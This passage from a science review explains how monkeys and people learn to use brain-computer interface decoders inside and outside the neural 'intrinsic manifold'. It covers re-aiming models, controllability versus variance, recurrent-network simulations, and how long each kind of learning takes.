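A few hundred trials is a short time to learn a skill. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the monkeys learned within-manifold decoders through the fast adjustments people make when a familiar movement goes slightly wrong, while outside-manifold decoders required the slower processes behind new skills and might be learnable with several days of practice. The experiment cannot show whether the circuit was unable to produce a pattern or the monkey did not find it in time. If a monkey searches by varying its activity from trial to trial, and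 most of that variation lies in the manifold, it will seldom try an outside-manifold pattern and learn that it earns juice. Equalizing the number of possible decoders for monkey L did not remove this disadvantage.

A manifold estimated from calibration data can predict which kind of decoder a monkey will learn better, but it leaves much of the difference between individual decoders unexplained. If the manifold alone determined learning, the monkeys should have learned all the within-manifold decoders about equally well, since existing activity patterns could operate every one. The team tried to predict the differences from properties they had already measured, but the results were inconsistent between the two monkeys. Monkey J learned more when the new decoder hurt its performance more at the start. Monkey L showed no such relation for within-manifold decoders, and for outside-manifold ones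 it learned less when the initial drop was larger. The team guesses that difficulty motivated one monkey and frustrated the other. Larger angles between the old and new decoders also went with less learning in monkey L, but not in monkey J.

### The same contrast in people

*Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback* (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the experiment on people without implanted electrodes. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Twenty participants first used a joystick to steer an avatar through a virtual arena while lying in the scanner. The researchers then fitted a 20-dimensional manifold to each person's activity in brain regions involved in navigation, using a method that allows the manifold to curve.

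In later sessions, the participants steered with their brain activity. Every two seconds, a computer converted a new scan into a turning angle for the avatar. Brain activity had only partial control at first (20 percent in the first of these sessions), and its share rose or fell with the participant's performance. The researchers measured learning by how much this share grew during a session.

The experiment compared three decoders, each reading one component of the manifold: the component with the most variance, the second most, or the least. Participants learned to use the first two decoders but not the third. Their activity also shifted toward the trained component during sessions with the first two, but not significantly with the third. Everyone started with the highest-variance component, so practice cannot explain their success with it. Half the participants then used the second-ranked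 component before the lowest-ranked one, and half did the reverse.

Busch and colleagues call the lowest-ranked component "off-manifold", but it is part of the manifold they fitted. In the three-neuron example, it would be a direction within the plane along which activity varies little, not one perpendicular to the plane. Their experiment therefore tests whether people can learn to control a component that normally varies little, which is not what the monkey experiment tested. A component with little variance may also be harder to measure, so the participants might have failed because their feedback was noisier.

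The full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. In the Yale news article *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts*, Dalton (2026) reports that participants learned the decoders that followed the manifold in less than an hour, whereas many earlier fMRI systems took up to ten long sessions and about a third of people never learned to use them. Dalton says the third decoder required patterns that the brain does not naturally generate, but this is stronger than the 2024 definition supports, because activity did vary slightly along the lowest-ranked component.

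Swanson School of Engineering's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) calls the study the first extension of these ideas to the human brain. It quotes Aaron Batista, one of the two senior researchers on the monkey experiment, who wrote a commentary on the new work. The human result is valuable because a different laboratory, using a much coarser measurement of a different part of the brain, also found that some decoders are far easier to learn than others. The evidence for a limit at the edge of the manifold comes mainly from the monkeys.

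## Limits inside the manifold and what days of practice change

Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys usually regained good control of a within-manifold decoder in an hour or two, but they never controlled it as well as they had controlled the intuitive one. The manifold alone cannot explain this shortfall, because a within-manifold decoder reads ten factors that the monkey's motor cortex already varies, and some combination of them should move the cursor as fast as before.

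In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) looked for a limit on learning within the manifold. They reanalyzed the within-manifold sessions of monkeys J and L and added sessions from a third monkey, N. Of the 53 sessions, they kept the 48 in which both success rate and speed improved significantly. In one session, monkey J hit every target with the intuitive decoder, taking 0.88 seconds on average. In its first 50 trials with the new decoder, it hit 18% of the targets and took 3.73 seconds. At its best with the new decoder, it hit every target again but took 1.88 seconds, about twice as long as with the intuitive decoder.

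### Three ways to use a new decoder

The team compared three strategies that a monkey's brain might use. To illustrate them with two invented factors, a and b, suppose the cursor's velocity is 2a + b with the old decoder and a + 2b with the new one. Before the decoder changes, activity fills an ellipse that reaches 10 units from the center along a and 5 units along b. The manifold is the whole plane, but the population actually produces only the patterns in the ellipse, which make up its repertoire.

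With the old decoder, the fastest pattern in the ellipse is about (9.7, 1.2), which gives a velocity of 20.6. The same pattern gives only 12.1 with the new decoder. The strategies differ in how they make up the loss:

- In reassociation, the population keeps its repertoire and uses different patterns from it for each movement. The best pattern in the ellipse is now (7.1, 3.5), which gives 14.1, and no other pattern in the repertoire does better.
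- In rescaling, activity stretches along factors that have lost influence over the cursor and shrinks along factors that have gained it. Doubling a and halving b restores the old velocity exactly, because 2a + 2(b/2) = 2a + b.
- In realignment, the population produces whatever patterns in the manifold work best, including ones it has never produced before. Activity spreads along the direction (1, 2) until some neuron reaches the limit of its firing rate.

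To predict the recordings under each strategy, Golub and colleagues calculated the distribution of activity patterns that would perform best with the new decoder for each of eight movement directions. Every distribution had to stay in the ten-dimensional manifold, vary by a realistic amount, and keep each unit's firing within the range seen in the trials before the change. The predictions for realignment had no further restrictions, while those for rescaling had to use a rescaled repertoire and those for reassociation had to use the original one. The team used the mean and covariance of each distribution to draw simulated patterns, which they compared with the real ones. The calculations used no activity recorded after the change of decoder, so any of the predictions could have turned out to be wrong.

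### Measuring a change of repertoire

The team compared activity from the last 50 successful trials with the intuitive decoder to activity from the monkey's best 50 trials with the new one. For each pattern from the later trials, they calculated

d = ρ/ν − 1

where ρ is the distance from that pattern to its fifth-nearest neighbor among the earlier patterns, and ν is the average distance from an earlier pattern to its own fifth-nearest neighbor. (The full formula also has a small correction for sample size.) They measured distances relative to the spread of the earlier activity, so that the few factors with the most variance would not dominate.

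If the repertoire has not changed, the later patterns are as close to the earlier ones as the earlier ones are to each other, and d is about zero. If ρ is 1.5 and ν is 1, d is 0.5, so the pattern lies somewhat outside the old repertoire. A negative d means the repertoire has contracted.

The measured change was close to zero and did not differ significantly from what reassociation predicted. Realignment and rescaling both predicted much larger changes. A contraction and a shift can cancel out in d, so the team also measured how much the activity varied along the directions each decoder reads. Neither amount changed significantly, whereas realignment predicted an increase along the new decoder's directions and rescaling predicted an increase along the old decoder's directions.

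Reassociation also predicted how long the monkeys would take to reach the targets after learning. Realignment would have made them much faster than they were. Golub and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from better aim, since the cursor's moment-to-moment speed hardly rose.

The cloud of patterns for each direction moved much further than it would have if the monkey had only partially realigned its activity, and it took in patterns that the monkey had previously used for other directions. Moving 15% of the way to full realignment would have been enough to explain the improvement, but it would have moved the clouds only slightly. Because the clouds gained patterns, the monkeys also can't merely have stopped using the ones that no longer worked.

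Realignment may contribute a little in the first hours of practice. The monkeys tended to improve more in sessions where activity spread more along the new decoder's directions, though the relation was clearly significant only in monkey N.

The monkeys do not seem to have kept their old patterns just because these were good enough. Some new decoders work much better with the old repertoire than others, but the repertoire did not change more when the old patterns worked badly, and by one measure it changed slightly less. Long experience with intuitive decoders does not explain the result either. Monkey J had used them for 19 months before the study and the other two for about two months, but all three relied on reassociation.

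The short-term limit is therefore tighter than the manifold. A monkey can usually learn a within-manifold decoder, but its performance depends on the best of the patterns it already produces. Golub and colleagues thought the inputs to motor cortex had probably changed, since new connections within motor cortex would likely have altered the repertoire. They also suggested that realignment might happen in parallel but take days or weeks to have much effect.

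### Sequences that run only one way

A repertoire specifies which patterns a population can produce, but not the order in which it can produce them. Neurons in a circuit excite and inhibit each other, so activity at one moment influences activity at the next. A simple model of this is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t)

where A describes the effect of the circuit's connections and u is the input from elsewhere.

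Suppose A turns the activity by 30 degrees at each step without changing its length. With no input, the activity travels around a circle in one direction. Holding it still requires an input at every step that cancels the turn and is about 0.52 times as long as the activity vector. Making it travel backwards at the same speed requires an input as long as the activity vector. Every pattern on the circle is in the repertoire, but the network may not be able to produce them in reverse order if its inputs are too weak.

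Oby and colleagues tested whether real activity has this property in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), they showed rhesus monkeys their own neural activity in real time as a cursor on a screen. The monkeys then had to move the cursor so that it followed the natural sequence of activity, ran backwards along it or left it sideways. Pecchia adds in *The one-way paths of neural population activity* that visual feedback showed the monkeys how to break the natural sequences and that they were rewarded for doing so.

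The animals could not depart from the sequences; Aaron Batista, one of the senior researchers, called it "nearly impossible" for them. The University of Pittsburgh describes the practice as extended, but Byron Yu, another senior researcher, told Pecchia that the sequences were "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale". The experiment therefore establishes a limit on fast learning but does not show what a week of practice would do. In a commentary on the work, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) similarly concludes that the sequences cannot change rapidly.

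A poor search is a less plausible explanation for this result than for the failures with outside-manifold decoders. Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys might never have tried the patterns they needed, but in the later experiment the screen showed the animals which path to take. These animals may still have understood the path without finding a command that would produce it.

The order of activity matters for any readout that combines several moments. When a score depends only on the pattern at one instant, a network may be able to raise it by passing through a suitable pattern at any time. But if the score requires pattern Q followed by pattern P, and the circuit naturally goes from P to Q, the network may fail to raise it even though it regularly produces both patterns.

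### A faster change in human brain waves

*De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports an experiment in which neural activity reorganized within two hours. The researchers recorded electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 21 people. Each person used one of three interfaces for 16 blocks of 20 trials. One had a fixed rule based on the natural response to attempting a hand movement, and another recalibrated after every block to suit the user's current activity.

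The third had a fixed but biologically unnatural rule. Participants tried to move a virtual tail, and their score rose when a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second weakened at the top of the head. Two obvious strategies, trying to move the feet and turning attention inward, normally strengthen that rhythm, so participants had to explore others. They also had to report which strategy they had used in each block.

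With this unnatural rule, the activity patterns for resting and for trying to move the tail shifted to better match what the interface required. Activity also adapted to the natural fixed rule, but not to the interface that kept recalibrating itself, presumably because the recalibration reduced the need for activity to change.

The finding does not directly contradict the monkey results. An EEG channel adds up the activity of millions of neurons, so a new pattern across the scalp could be a new combination of familiar patterns in separate brain areas. Iwama and colleagues also measured the change on a map made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar recordings close together but can distort the larger geometry, so a shift on the map is not the same as a population of neurons leaving a flat manifold. Still, a limit on neurons in one patch of motor cortex may not apply to activity across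 the whole brain.

### New patterns after days of practice

Sadtler and colleagues had given their monkeys a new scrambled decoder every session, so the monkeys had no chance to improve over several days. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), Oby, Golub and colleagues used longer training and introduced the difficult decoder in steps. According to the summary reprinted in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), the monkeys began over several days to produce new patterns that enabled them to control the cursor.

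The three-neuron example shows why changing the decoder in steps can help. Suppose the old decoder reads (1, −1, 1)/√3 and the new one reads (1, 1, −1)/√3. If the monkey produces its old pattern for moving right, the new decoder moves the cursor left at a third of the old speed. A decoder halfway between the two reads neuron 1 alone, so the old pattern still moves the cursor right, at 58% of the old speed. The monkey can therefore earn some juice from the start, and any variation that helps will earn it more. As the decoder changes further, the monkey can build on what it has just learned. If it had to use the final decoder immediately, it might rarely earn any juice.

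The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes When Mastering a New Skill* states that the team established a causal link between the new patterns and the new abilities. The interface makes this possible because the experimenters know exactly how any recorded pattern moves the cursor. They can also calculate how well the monkey would have done with only its old patterns, and any improvement beyond that must come from new ones.

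This kind of causal claim covers only the last step, in which neural activity moves the cursor. It does not show what changed in the brain to make the new activity patterns possible. The change could be in the connections within motor cortex, in its inputs, or in both.

*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* provides some evidence that connections within the motor cortex of mice change from day to day during learning. At the end of each day, researchers used light to stimulate groups of neurons and measured how other neurons responded. Pairs whose activity became more correlated while the mice learned to use an interface tended to have stronger connections afterwards. The relation was statistically clear but very weak, with a correlation of 0.06 across about 82,000 pairs in six mice, which leaves almost all of the variation in connection strength unexplained.

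*Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface* reports another experiment, in which two monkeys improved their cursor control over about a week but did not reach high accuracy. Their neural activity became more variable along the directions that moved the cursor, a sign of realignment that had been nearly absent after an hour or two in the earlier work. Individual neurons also changed their preferred directions in ways that suited the decoder.

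### The same decoder for weeks

In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) gave two monkeys an even better chance to learn by keeping the decoder and the recorded neurons the same for up to 19 days. Earlier researchers had often refitted the decoder every morning to whatever neurons they could record that day, so the animals may have had to learn a somewhat different task each time. Ganguly and Carmena found small groups of neurons, 15 in monkey P and 10 in monkey R, whose signals stayed recognizable from day to day, and fitted a linear decoder to them once, while the monkey moved its arm.

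Both monkeys steadily became faster and more accurate. A later analysis of the experiment, *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, examined the improvement over the first 2,250 trials, several times as many as Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys had with a perturbed decoder. Monkey P's performance leveled off after day 8. From then on, 14 of its 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction, and the monkey could perform accurately within the first five minutes of a session.

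The monkeys learned to control the cursor with a pattern across most of the group, and could not rely on just one or two useful neurons. When the experimenters removed three randomly chosen neurons from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, and the average time to reach a target rose from 2.5 to 5.3 seconds.

Ganguly and Carmena then scrambled a decoder for 41 neurons in monkey P, so that it no longer predicted the position of the monkey's limb. They report that a stable pattern of activity formed with this decoder too. Together with the 2019 results, this suggests that many failures in the one-day experiments were due to too little practice.

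But a scrambled decoder for a small group of neurons may be an easier test. With a ten-dimensional manifold, the share of a random direction's squared length that lies inside the manifold is on average 1/9 for 90 neurons and about 1/4 for 41. The activity would then have to travel about 2 units instead of 3 to move the score by one. Ganguly and Carmena did not classify their decoders as inside or outside a manifold, so their experiment cannot show how far the monkey had to go beyond its existing patterns.

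Weeks of use do not necessarily change neural activity. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* describes a paralyzed woman who controlled a brain-computer interface by attempting to move individual fingers. The neural patterns for some fingers were so similar that the decoder confused them, and she knew which ones. But over weeks the patterns hardly changed and did not become easier to distinguish. The researchers had not altered the decoder to force a change, and she received feedback only after each attempt. Continuous feedback might have helped her find better patterns, as it did for users in other studies.

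### What learning leaves behind

Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that learning a new decoder left a change in neural activity that remained after the familiar decoder returned. They analyzed 43 sessions from the three monkeys, in which each animal used a familiar decoder, learned a within-manifold one and then switched back. This had been uncertain because a brain that learns a new decoder by changing how it uses old patterns might lose the skill as soon as the old decoder returns. Sadtler and colleagues had seen performance dip briefly at that point and then recover, which could have meant that the activity went back to what it had been.

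Because the decoders' formulas are known, the team could take neural activity recorded while the monkey used the familiar decoder and calculate how fast the new decoder would have moved the cursor toward the target. The memory trace is this speed after the monkey learned the new decoder minus the speed before. For one target, it was 14.5 millimeters per second.

The trace was positive on average across all 344 combinations of session and target, and positive in 218 of them. Activity for a familiar task had become better suited to the newly learned one, even though the monkeys got no reward for this. The trace tended to be larger for targets where the monkey had learned more. In monkey L, which generally learned the least, the average trace was not significantly different from zero. Electrode drift is unlikely to explain the trace, because drift that helped the cursor move toward one target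 would usually hinder it toward the opposite one.

The trace did not seem to harm the familiar skill. The monkeys reached 48 targets faster than before and 296 more slowly, and the trace was larger for the 48. The invented decoders from earlier in this section show how a trace can leave the skill intact. Moving from the pattern (7, 1) to (6, 3) leaves 2a + b at 15 but raises a + 2b from 9 to 12. The real decoders read two dimensions out of ten, which leaves eight in which activity can change without moving the cursor.

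Among the 218 positive traces, most of the change was in free directions, meaning those that did not affect the familiar cursor. This was partly to be expected once the monkeys had regained control, since a large change in the other directions would have disturbed the cursor. More surprisingly, activity in the free directions moved toward patterns that suited the new decoder, instead of returning to its old position or drifting at random.

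In the sessions with the longest return to the familiar decoder, the trace was still there at the end. The activity had also not retraced the path it took during learning, so the monkeys were not just forgetting the new decoder. Losey and colleagues suggest that the trace could give an animal a head start if it met the new decoder again, but they did not test whether the animal would also learn faster. They followed the trace for only about an hour, so they could not tell whether it becomes part of a long-term memory.

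A readout can therefore remain easier to move after the network is no longer rewarded for moving it. A network's activity during an ordinary task depends partly on what it has recently learned, even when its behavior looks the same.

### How long each kind of learning took

In these experiments, subjects learn fastest when they are correcting for a decoder that rotates the effect of neurons on the cursor. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* puts this at tens to hundreds of trials. The table orders the main results by how long the subjects had, not by how long they would have needed. No experiment in the table tested reversed sequences over days or weeks.

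| Time allowed | Task | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | Fire a neuron without its usual muscle activity | Learned | Fetz and Finocchio |
| Tens to hundreds of trials | Correct for a rotated decoder | Learned | *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* |
| One to two hours | Use a within-manifold decoder | Mostly learned, with old patterns | Golub and colleagues |
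| One to two hours | Use an outside-manifold decoder | Little or no learning | Sadtler and colleagues |
| One to two hours | Reverse a natural sequence of activity | Not learned | Pecchia |
| Under two hours | Weaken a brain rhythm by an unnatural rule | Scalp activity shifted toward the rule | Iwama and colleagues |
| Several days | Control a cursor that requires new patterns | Learned, with new patterns | MindBlog |
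| About a week | Steer with groups of neurons assigned to directions | Improved, but not to high accuracy | *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface* |
| Up to 19 days | Use one fixed decoder | Learned, and stable after day 8 in one monkey | Ganguly and Carmena |
| Weeks | Attempt finger movements with an unperturbed decoder | Neural patterns hardly changed | *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* |

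## Learning through the inputs while the connections stay fixed

Monkeys that fail to learn an outside-manifold decoder in one session can learn one over several days. Practice may rewire motor cortex until it can produce the new patterns. Or motor cortex may have been able to produce them all along, and the animal needs days to find the right commands to send it. The second account extends re-aiming, the strategy that Hwang and colleagues' monkeys seemed to use when they controlled a neuron by planning a reach. *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* simulates re-aiming in a model circuit and compares the circuit's learning with that of real animals.

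### A search over a few commands

Monkeys often master a new decoder in tens to hundreds of trials, which is hard to explain if they learn by adjusting the trillions of synapses in motor cortex. A monkey doesn't know the decoder's formula, so it can discover only by trial and error which changes help, and this search becomes very slow when there are many quantities to adjust. Re-aiming could explain the speed, because the monkey would adjust only a few quantities, such as the direction and speed of an imagined reach.

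In the model, these quantities are command variables, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. They set the firing rates u of 256 upstream neurons, which drive 256 neurons in a simulated motor cortex:

u = [Uθ]₊

τ dx/dt = −x + W r + W_in u, with r = [x]₊

The vector x contains the neurons' internal potentials, and r contains their firing rates. W contains the connections within motor cortex, W_in contains the connections from the upstream neurons, and U contains the effect of each command variable on each upstream neuron. The time constant τ is 200 milliseconds, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, because a firing rate cannot be negative. The team chose all the connections at random and then kept them fixed.

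A simulated trial starts with a silent motor cortex and holds one command constant for a second. The decoder D then converts the firing rates into a cursor movement, y = Dr. To learn a decoder, the model looks for the command that minimizes

|y − y*|² + γ|u|²

where y* is the movement that the target requires and the second term is a metabolic cost, which rules out commands that need implausibly strong upstream firing. A computer found the best command by testing a large number of them. The model therefore predicts what an animal will be able to do once it has learned, but not how it searches.

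### Why two commands are enough for some decoders

The team simulated Sadtler and colleagues' experiment, starting with the calibration trials. While the simulated animal watched a cursor travel to eight targets, the team set θ₁ and θ₂ to the cursor's direction and kept all other command variables at zero. It took eight principal components to account for 95% of the variance in the resulting activity, and these defined the model's intrinsic manifold. Two variables can produce activity that spans eight dimensions because the circuit is nonlinear and maps them onto a curved surface.

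The team then built 100 within-manifold and 100 outside-manifold decoders and let the model re-aim using only θ₁ and θ₂. The best commands usually moved the cursor about as far as the targets required with the within-manifold decoders, but most movements fell far short with the outside-manifold ones. Nearly all the activity that the two variables could produce lay inside the eight dimensions, so it had little effect on the outside-manifold decoders, which mostly read other directions.

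In the three-neuron example from the first section, suppose θ₁ drives the pattern (1, −1, 1) and θ₂ drives (1, 2, 1). Neither can move a readout of the difference between neurons 1 and 3, but the circuit may still allow those neurons to change independently. If a third command variable, θ₃, excited neuron 1 alone, the animal could easily move the readout, and a recording made while θ₃ was zero would not reveal this.

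An intrinsic manifold can therefore be narrow because the experimenter's task used few of the available inputs. This changes what the monkeys' failures mean, because Sadtler and colleagues estimated each manifold from about a minute of activity during one simple task.

### What the theory gets right about the monkeys

The model also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. Firing rates can rise far but cannot fall below zero, so the patterns a circuit can reach form a cone that opens away from the origin. The average pattern lies near the middle of this cone. If a new decoder turns that average pattern into an upward push on the cursor, the animal should be able to move the cursor up faster than down, however much it practices.

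In the simulations, the top speed toward a target fell as the angle between the target and this favored direction grew (correlation −0.66). The same relation appeared across 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys (correlation −0.41). The angle accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the monkeys' speed, but the absence of this relation would have counted against the theory. The result is weaker evidence for re-aiming in particular, because any kind of learning that kept the old repertoire would probably produce a similar bias.

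Re-aiming can also look like control of individual neurons. In some experiments, the new decoder rotates the direction in which certain neurons push the cursor and leaves the other neurons' contributions unchanged. After practice, the preferred directions of the rotated neurons shift more than those of the others, as if the brain had identified the altered neurons. When the decoder rotated the contributions of half the model's neurons by 75 degrees, those neurons also shifted more than the rest, even though learning in the model adjusted nothing specific to any neuron. The model needed more than two command variables to produce this difference. Its neurons shifted by 30 to 60 degrees, compared with 20 to 40 degrees in the monkeys.

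The team also rewarded the model for making one neuron fire more than another, using 500 random pairs. In most pairs, re-aiming could make at least one of the neurons fire more than the other. Re-aiming failed when the two neurons rose and fell together across nearly all the patterns that the commands could produce. Clancy and colleagues had similarly found that mice did worse at such a task when the chosen neurons had been more correlated beforehand. But the model does not explain why some neurons not chosen for the task fell silent in those mice late in learning.

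The basic model also does not explain Losey and colleagues' memory trace. If motor cortex is unchanged and the animal returns to its old commands, the old activity should return too. The team suggests that the upstream neurons might also carry information about the recent context or a memory of the task.

### More commands for harder decoders

To explain how monkeys learn outside-manifold decoders over days, the team let the model use more command variables, an approach the team calls generalized re-aiming. Performance improved with each addition. With about 15 to 20 variables, the model did as well with outside-manifold decoders as it had with within-manifold ones using two. Simulated circuits with other patterns of connections needed fewer than ten.

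Learning would be slower because the search is larger. If an animal tried five settings of every variable, it would have 25 combinations to test with two variables and about 30 billion with 15. Monkeys presumably search less blindly, but they would still need signs of progress, which may be why Oby and colleagues' monkeys needed a decoder that changed in steps. An animal also learns from the calibration task which two variables matter for a within-manifold decoder, but it gets little information about the others.

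A reviewer of *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* objected that the extra variables are an assumption. Monkeys take much longer to learn outside-manifold decoders, and the reviewer suggested that a different mechanism, such as changes in synapses, might explain this better. The paper does not fit a model of synaptic change to the same data. The objection is strong because nobody has measured the number of command variables, and the team could raise it until the simulation succeeded.

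The team replied that slower learning does not require a new mechanism, because the same search takes longer with 10 to 20 variables than with two. It also pointed out that generalized re-aiming is limited, because the activity it produces levels off at about 12 effective dimensions as the number of commands grows. The orientation of this subspace depends on the fixed connections. Unlike re-aiming, changes in synapses could turn it in any direction.

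This difference suggests an experiment in which researchers record motor cortex during as wide a range of natural movements as possible, so that the estimated manifold includes everything the animal's commands can produce. They would then build a decoder outside that manifold, which the animal could learn to use only if its synapses changed. It would be hard to know whether the range of movements was wide enough, however. If the recordings missed a command, the animal might learn the decoder by re-aiming, and researchers could mistake this for rewiring.

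Even if re-aiming is correct, something upstream has to store the new commands. If the brain stored them by adjusting the synapses of another large circuit, it would again have to search over too many synapses. The team suggests that the upstream circuit might instead hold the commands in its ongoing activity, as in an earlier model of prefrontal cortex that adapts to rewards while its connections stay fixed.

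### Controllability is different from variance

A simple model shows exactly how controllability differs from variance. Suppose activity depends linearly on the input, x = Gu, where G is a table of gains. The score along a direction v is then

v·x = w·u, with w = Gᵀv

so w lists how strongly each input affects the score. Define the energy of an input as |u|², the sum of its squared values. For a given energy, the score is highest when u points the same way as w, and it then equals |w||u|. Raising the score by 1 therefore takes an energy of at least

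E = 1/|w|² = 1/(vᵀGGᵀv)

If w is zero, no input can move the score, however large it is.

The variance along v also depends on which inputs normally occur. If their covariance is Σ, the variance of the score is

wᵀΣw = vᵀGΣGᵀv

The energy formula does not contain Σ. Variance and energy agree only in special cases, such as when all inputs vary independently and by the same amount σ. The variance is then σ²/E, so the directions that vary most also take the least energy to move along.

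They can disagree badly when some inputs are rarely used. Consider three directions, each with its own input, where the spread is the input's standard deviation:

| Direction | Gain | Usual input spread | Variance in a recording | Energy to raise the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Idle | 3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1/9 |
| Disconnected | 0 | 1 | 0 | Impossible |

The idle direction has one hundredth of the busy direction's variance, yet moving it takes only a ninth as much energy. PCA would assign 99% of the variance to the busy direction. With some measurement noise, the idle and disconnected directions would look much alike, even though a network could learn to use the idle direction very effectively and could never move the disconnected one without new connections.

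Even a direction that takes little input to move along can take a long time to discover. If the usual inputs follow a bell curve, they raise the score by at least 1 about 37% of the time in the busy direction, but only about once in 2,300 moments in the idle one. A learner that relies on its normal variation would seldom discover that the idle input earns a reward. So variance may predict how soon learning begins, while controllability predicts how far it can eventually go. This would fit a decoder that monkeys cannot learn in an hour but can learn in a week.

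The same formula covers a circuit whose activity unfolds over time. With x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where B describes how inputs enter, an input affects the activity directly at the next step and through the circuit's connections after that. The table of gains becomes G = [B, AB, A²B, …], and

GGᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

Engineers call this sum the controllability Gramian. An input that reaches only neuron 1 can still move neuron 2 if neuron 1 excites it. When the connections are strong, a small input can be enough.

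Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024), in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics*, show that the covariance of the activity equals the Gramian if the circuit receives white noise, which is random input with no structure over time. In that case, PCA finds the directions that are easiest to control with inputs planned in advance. Kumar and colleagues assume white noise because recordings of neural activity usually don't include the inputs. If the real inputs are as uneven as those in the table, PCA will rank the directions incorrectly.

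Inputs can be planned in advance or adjusted using feedback. A monkey watching a cursor can correct the cursor's path as it moves, which requires the brain to estimate the current state and choose the next input accordingly. Kumar and colleagues developed a method for finding the directions in which feedback control is easiest. In several sets of neural recordings, these directions differed from the principal components, and activity along them predicted the animals' behavior better.

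### Simulated circuits that learn from feedback

The most direct link between controllability and the decoder experiments comes from a simulation study by Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*. They trained recurrent networks to move a cursor to eight targets. Each network received a target, a start signal, and continuous feedback about the cursor's remaining distance to the target. They then replaced the decoder with one of 170 within-manifold or 135 outside-manifold decoders, and let the connections carrying inputs into the circuit change while the connections inside it stayed fixed.

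These networks learn by changing how the same information about targets and errors enters the circuit, whereas a re-aiming animal sends new commands through old connections. In both cases, the recorded circuit processes its inputs as before.

After 200 trials with the within-manifold decoders, the networks had closed a median of 90% of the gap between their initial hit rate and 100%, compared with 40% for the outside-manifold decoders. (Going from 50% to 95% of targets would close 90% of the gap.) The networks also learned about twice as fast with the within-manifold decoders, although speeds varied widely within each kind, as they had in the monkeys.

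To measure controllability, the team sampled at least 300 points along each network's normal activity and calculated the directions in which feedback could push the activity from each point. The feedback could push it mainly along a few directions. The team then measured how much each decoder overlapped with the most controllable directions, usually about ten. With the intuitive decoder's overlap scaled to 1, the median overlap was 0.71 for within-manifold decoders and 0.29 for outside-manifold ones.

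The team also tried to explain why some decoders were easier to learn than others of the same kind. It used two measures: the decoder's controllability, and how much learning had changed the influence of feedback on the network's activity. For comparison, it fitted three models based on geometry. The table gives the share of variance each model explained in decoders held out from the fit:

| Measures used | Learning speed | Recovery of hit rate |
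|---|---|---|
| Controllability and change in feedback's influence | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Angle to the manifold and change in variance within it | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Angle to the old decoder and initial variance along the new one | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Angles to the old and intuitive decoders | 0.26 | 0.35 |

These figures overstate how complete the explanation is, because every model also used whether a decoder was inside or outside the manifold as a predictor. In a reply to reviewers, Gurnani and colleagues report that after they removed the average difference between the two kinds of decoder, their controllability measures explained 19% of the remaining variance in learning speed and 30% in recovery. The geometric measures did not reliably explain any of it. Controllability seems to add something, but most of the variation within each kind remains unexplained.

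The change in feedback's influence can also be measured only after the network has learned, so an engineer could not use it to predict whether a user will master a new decoder. The combined figure does not show how well controllability alone would predict learning.

### A narrow channel for control

Another simulation separates variance from controllability more cleanly. Gurnani and colleagues added a second network, a controller, which computed the feedback signal and could change with practice. In some versions the controller sent only four numbers at a time into the main circuit, a limit the team calls a control bottleneck. In another version it sent 12.

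Outside-manifold decoders were harder to learn than within-manifold ones only in the networks whose controller sent four signals. Networks with 12 control signals learned both kinds well. In both sets of networks, the main circuits' activity during the original task was similarly low-dimensional, and outside-manifold decoders were equally poorly aligned with the manifold, so these two properties alone don't explain the difference in learning.

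The changes in controllability were consistent with this result. The gap in overlap between the two kinds of decoder was 0.27 to 0.29 in the networks with four signals and 0.12 in the network with 12. Giving the narrow controller more adjustable connections did not close the learning gap, so the number of independent signals reaching the circuit mattered more than the complexity of the system producing them.

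A monkey's difficulty with outside-manifold decoders could have the same cause. Many upstream neurons project to motor cortex, but if their activity varies together during the task, they act as only a few independent inputs. If the animal learned to vary these neurons' activity separately, it could produce new patterns in motor cortex without changing the connections there.

All of this evidence comes from artificial networks, and the bottleneck comparison used only three of each design. The networks received feedback without delay, whereas visual signals take about 60 milliseconds to reach the relevant parts of a monkey's brain. After learning within-manifold decoders, the networks kept nearly all their activity in the old manifold, as the monkeys did. But the variance along the intuitive decoder's directions changed by about 40% in the networks, compared with roughly 5 to 20% in the monkeys.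 When the team let connections inside the circuit change instead, the gap between the two kinds of decoder disappeared. This is one reason the team favors changed inputs as the explanation for fast learning. The team leaves future experiments to test whether controllability measured in a real brain predicts what an animal will learn.

### Recordings that bear on where learning happens

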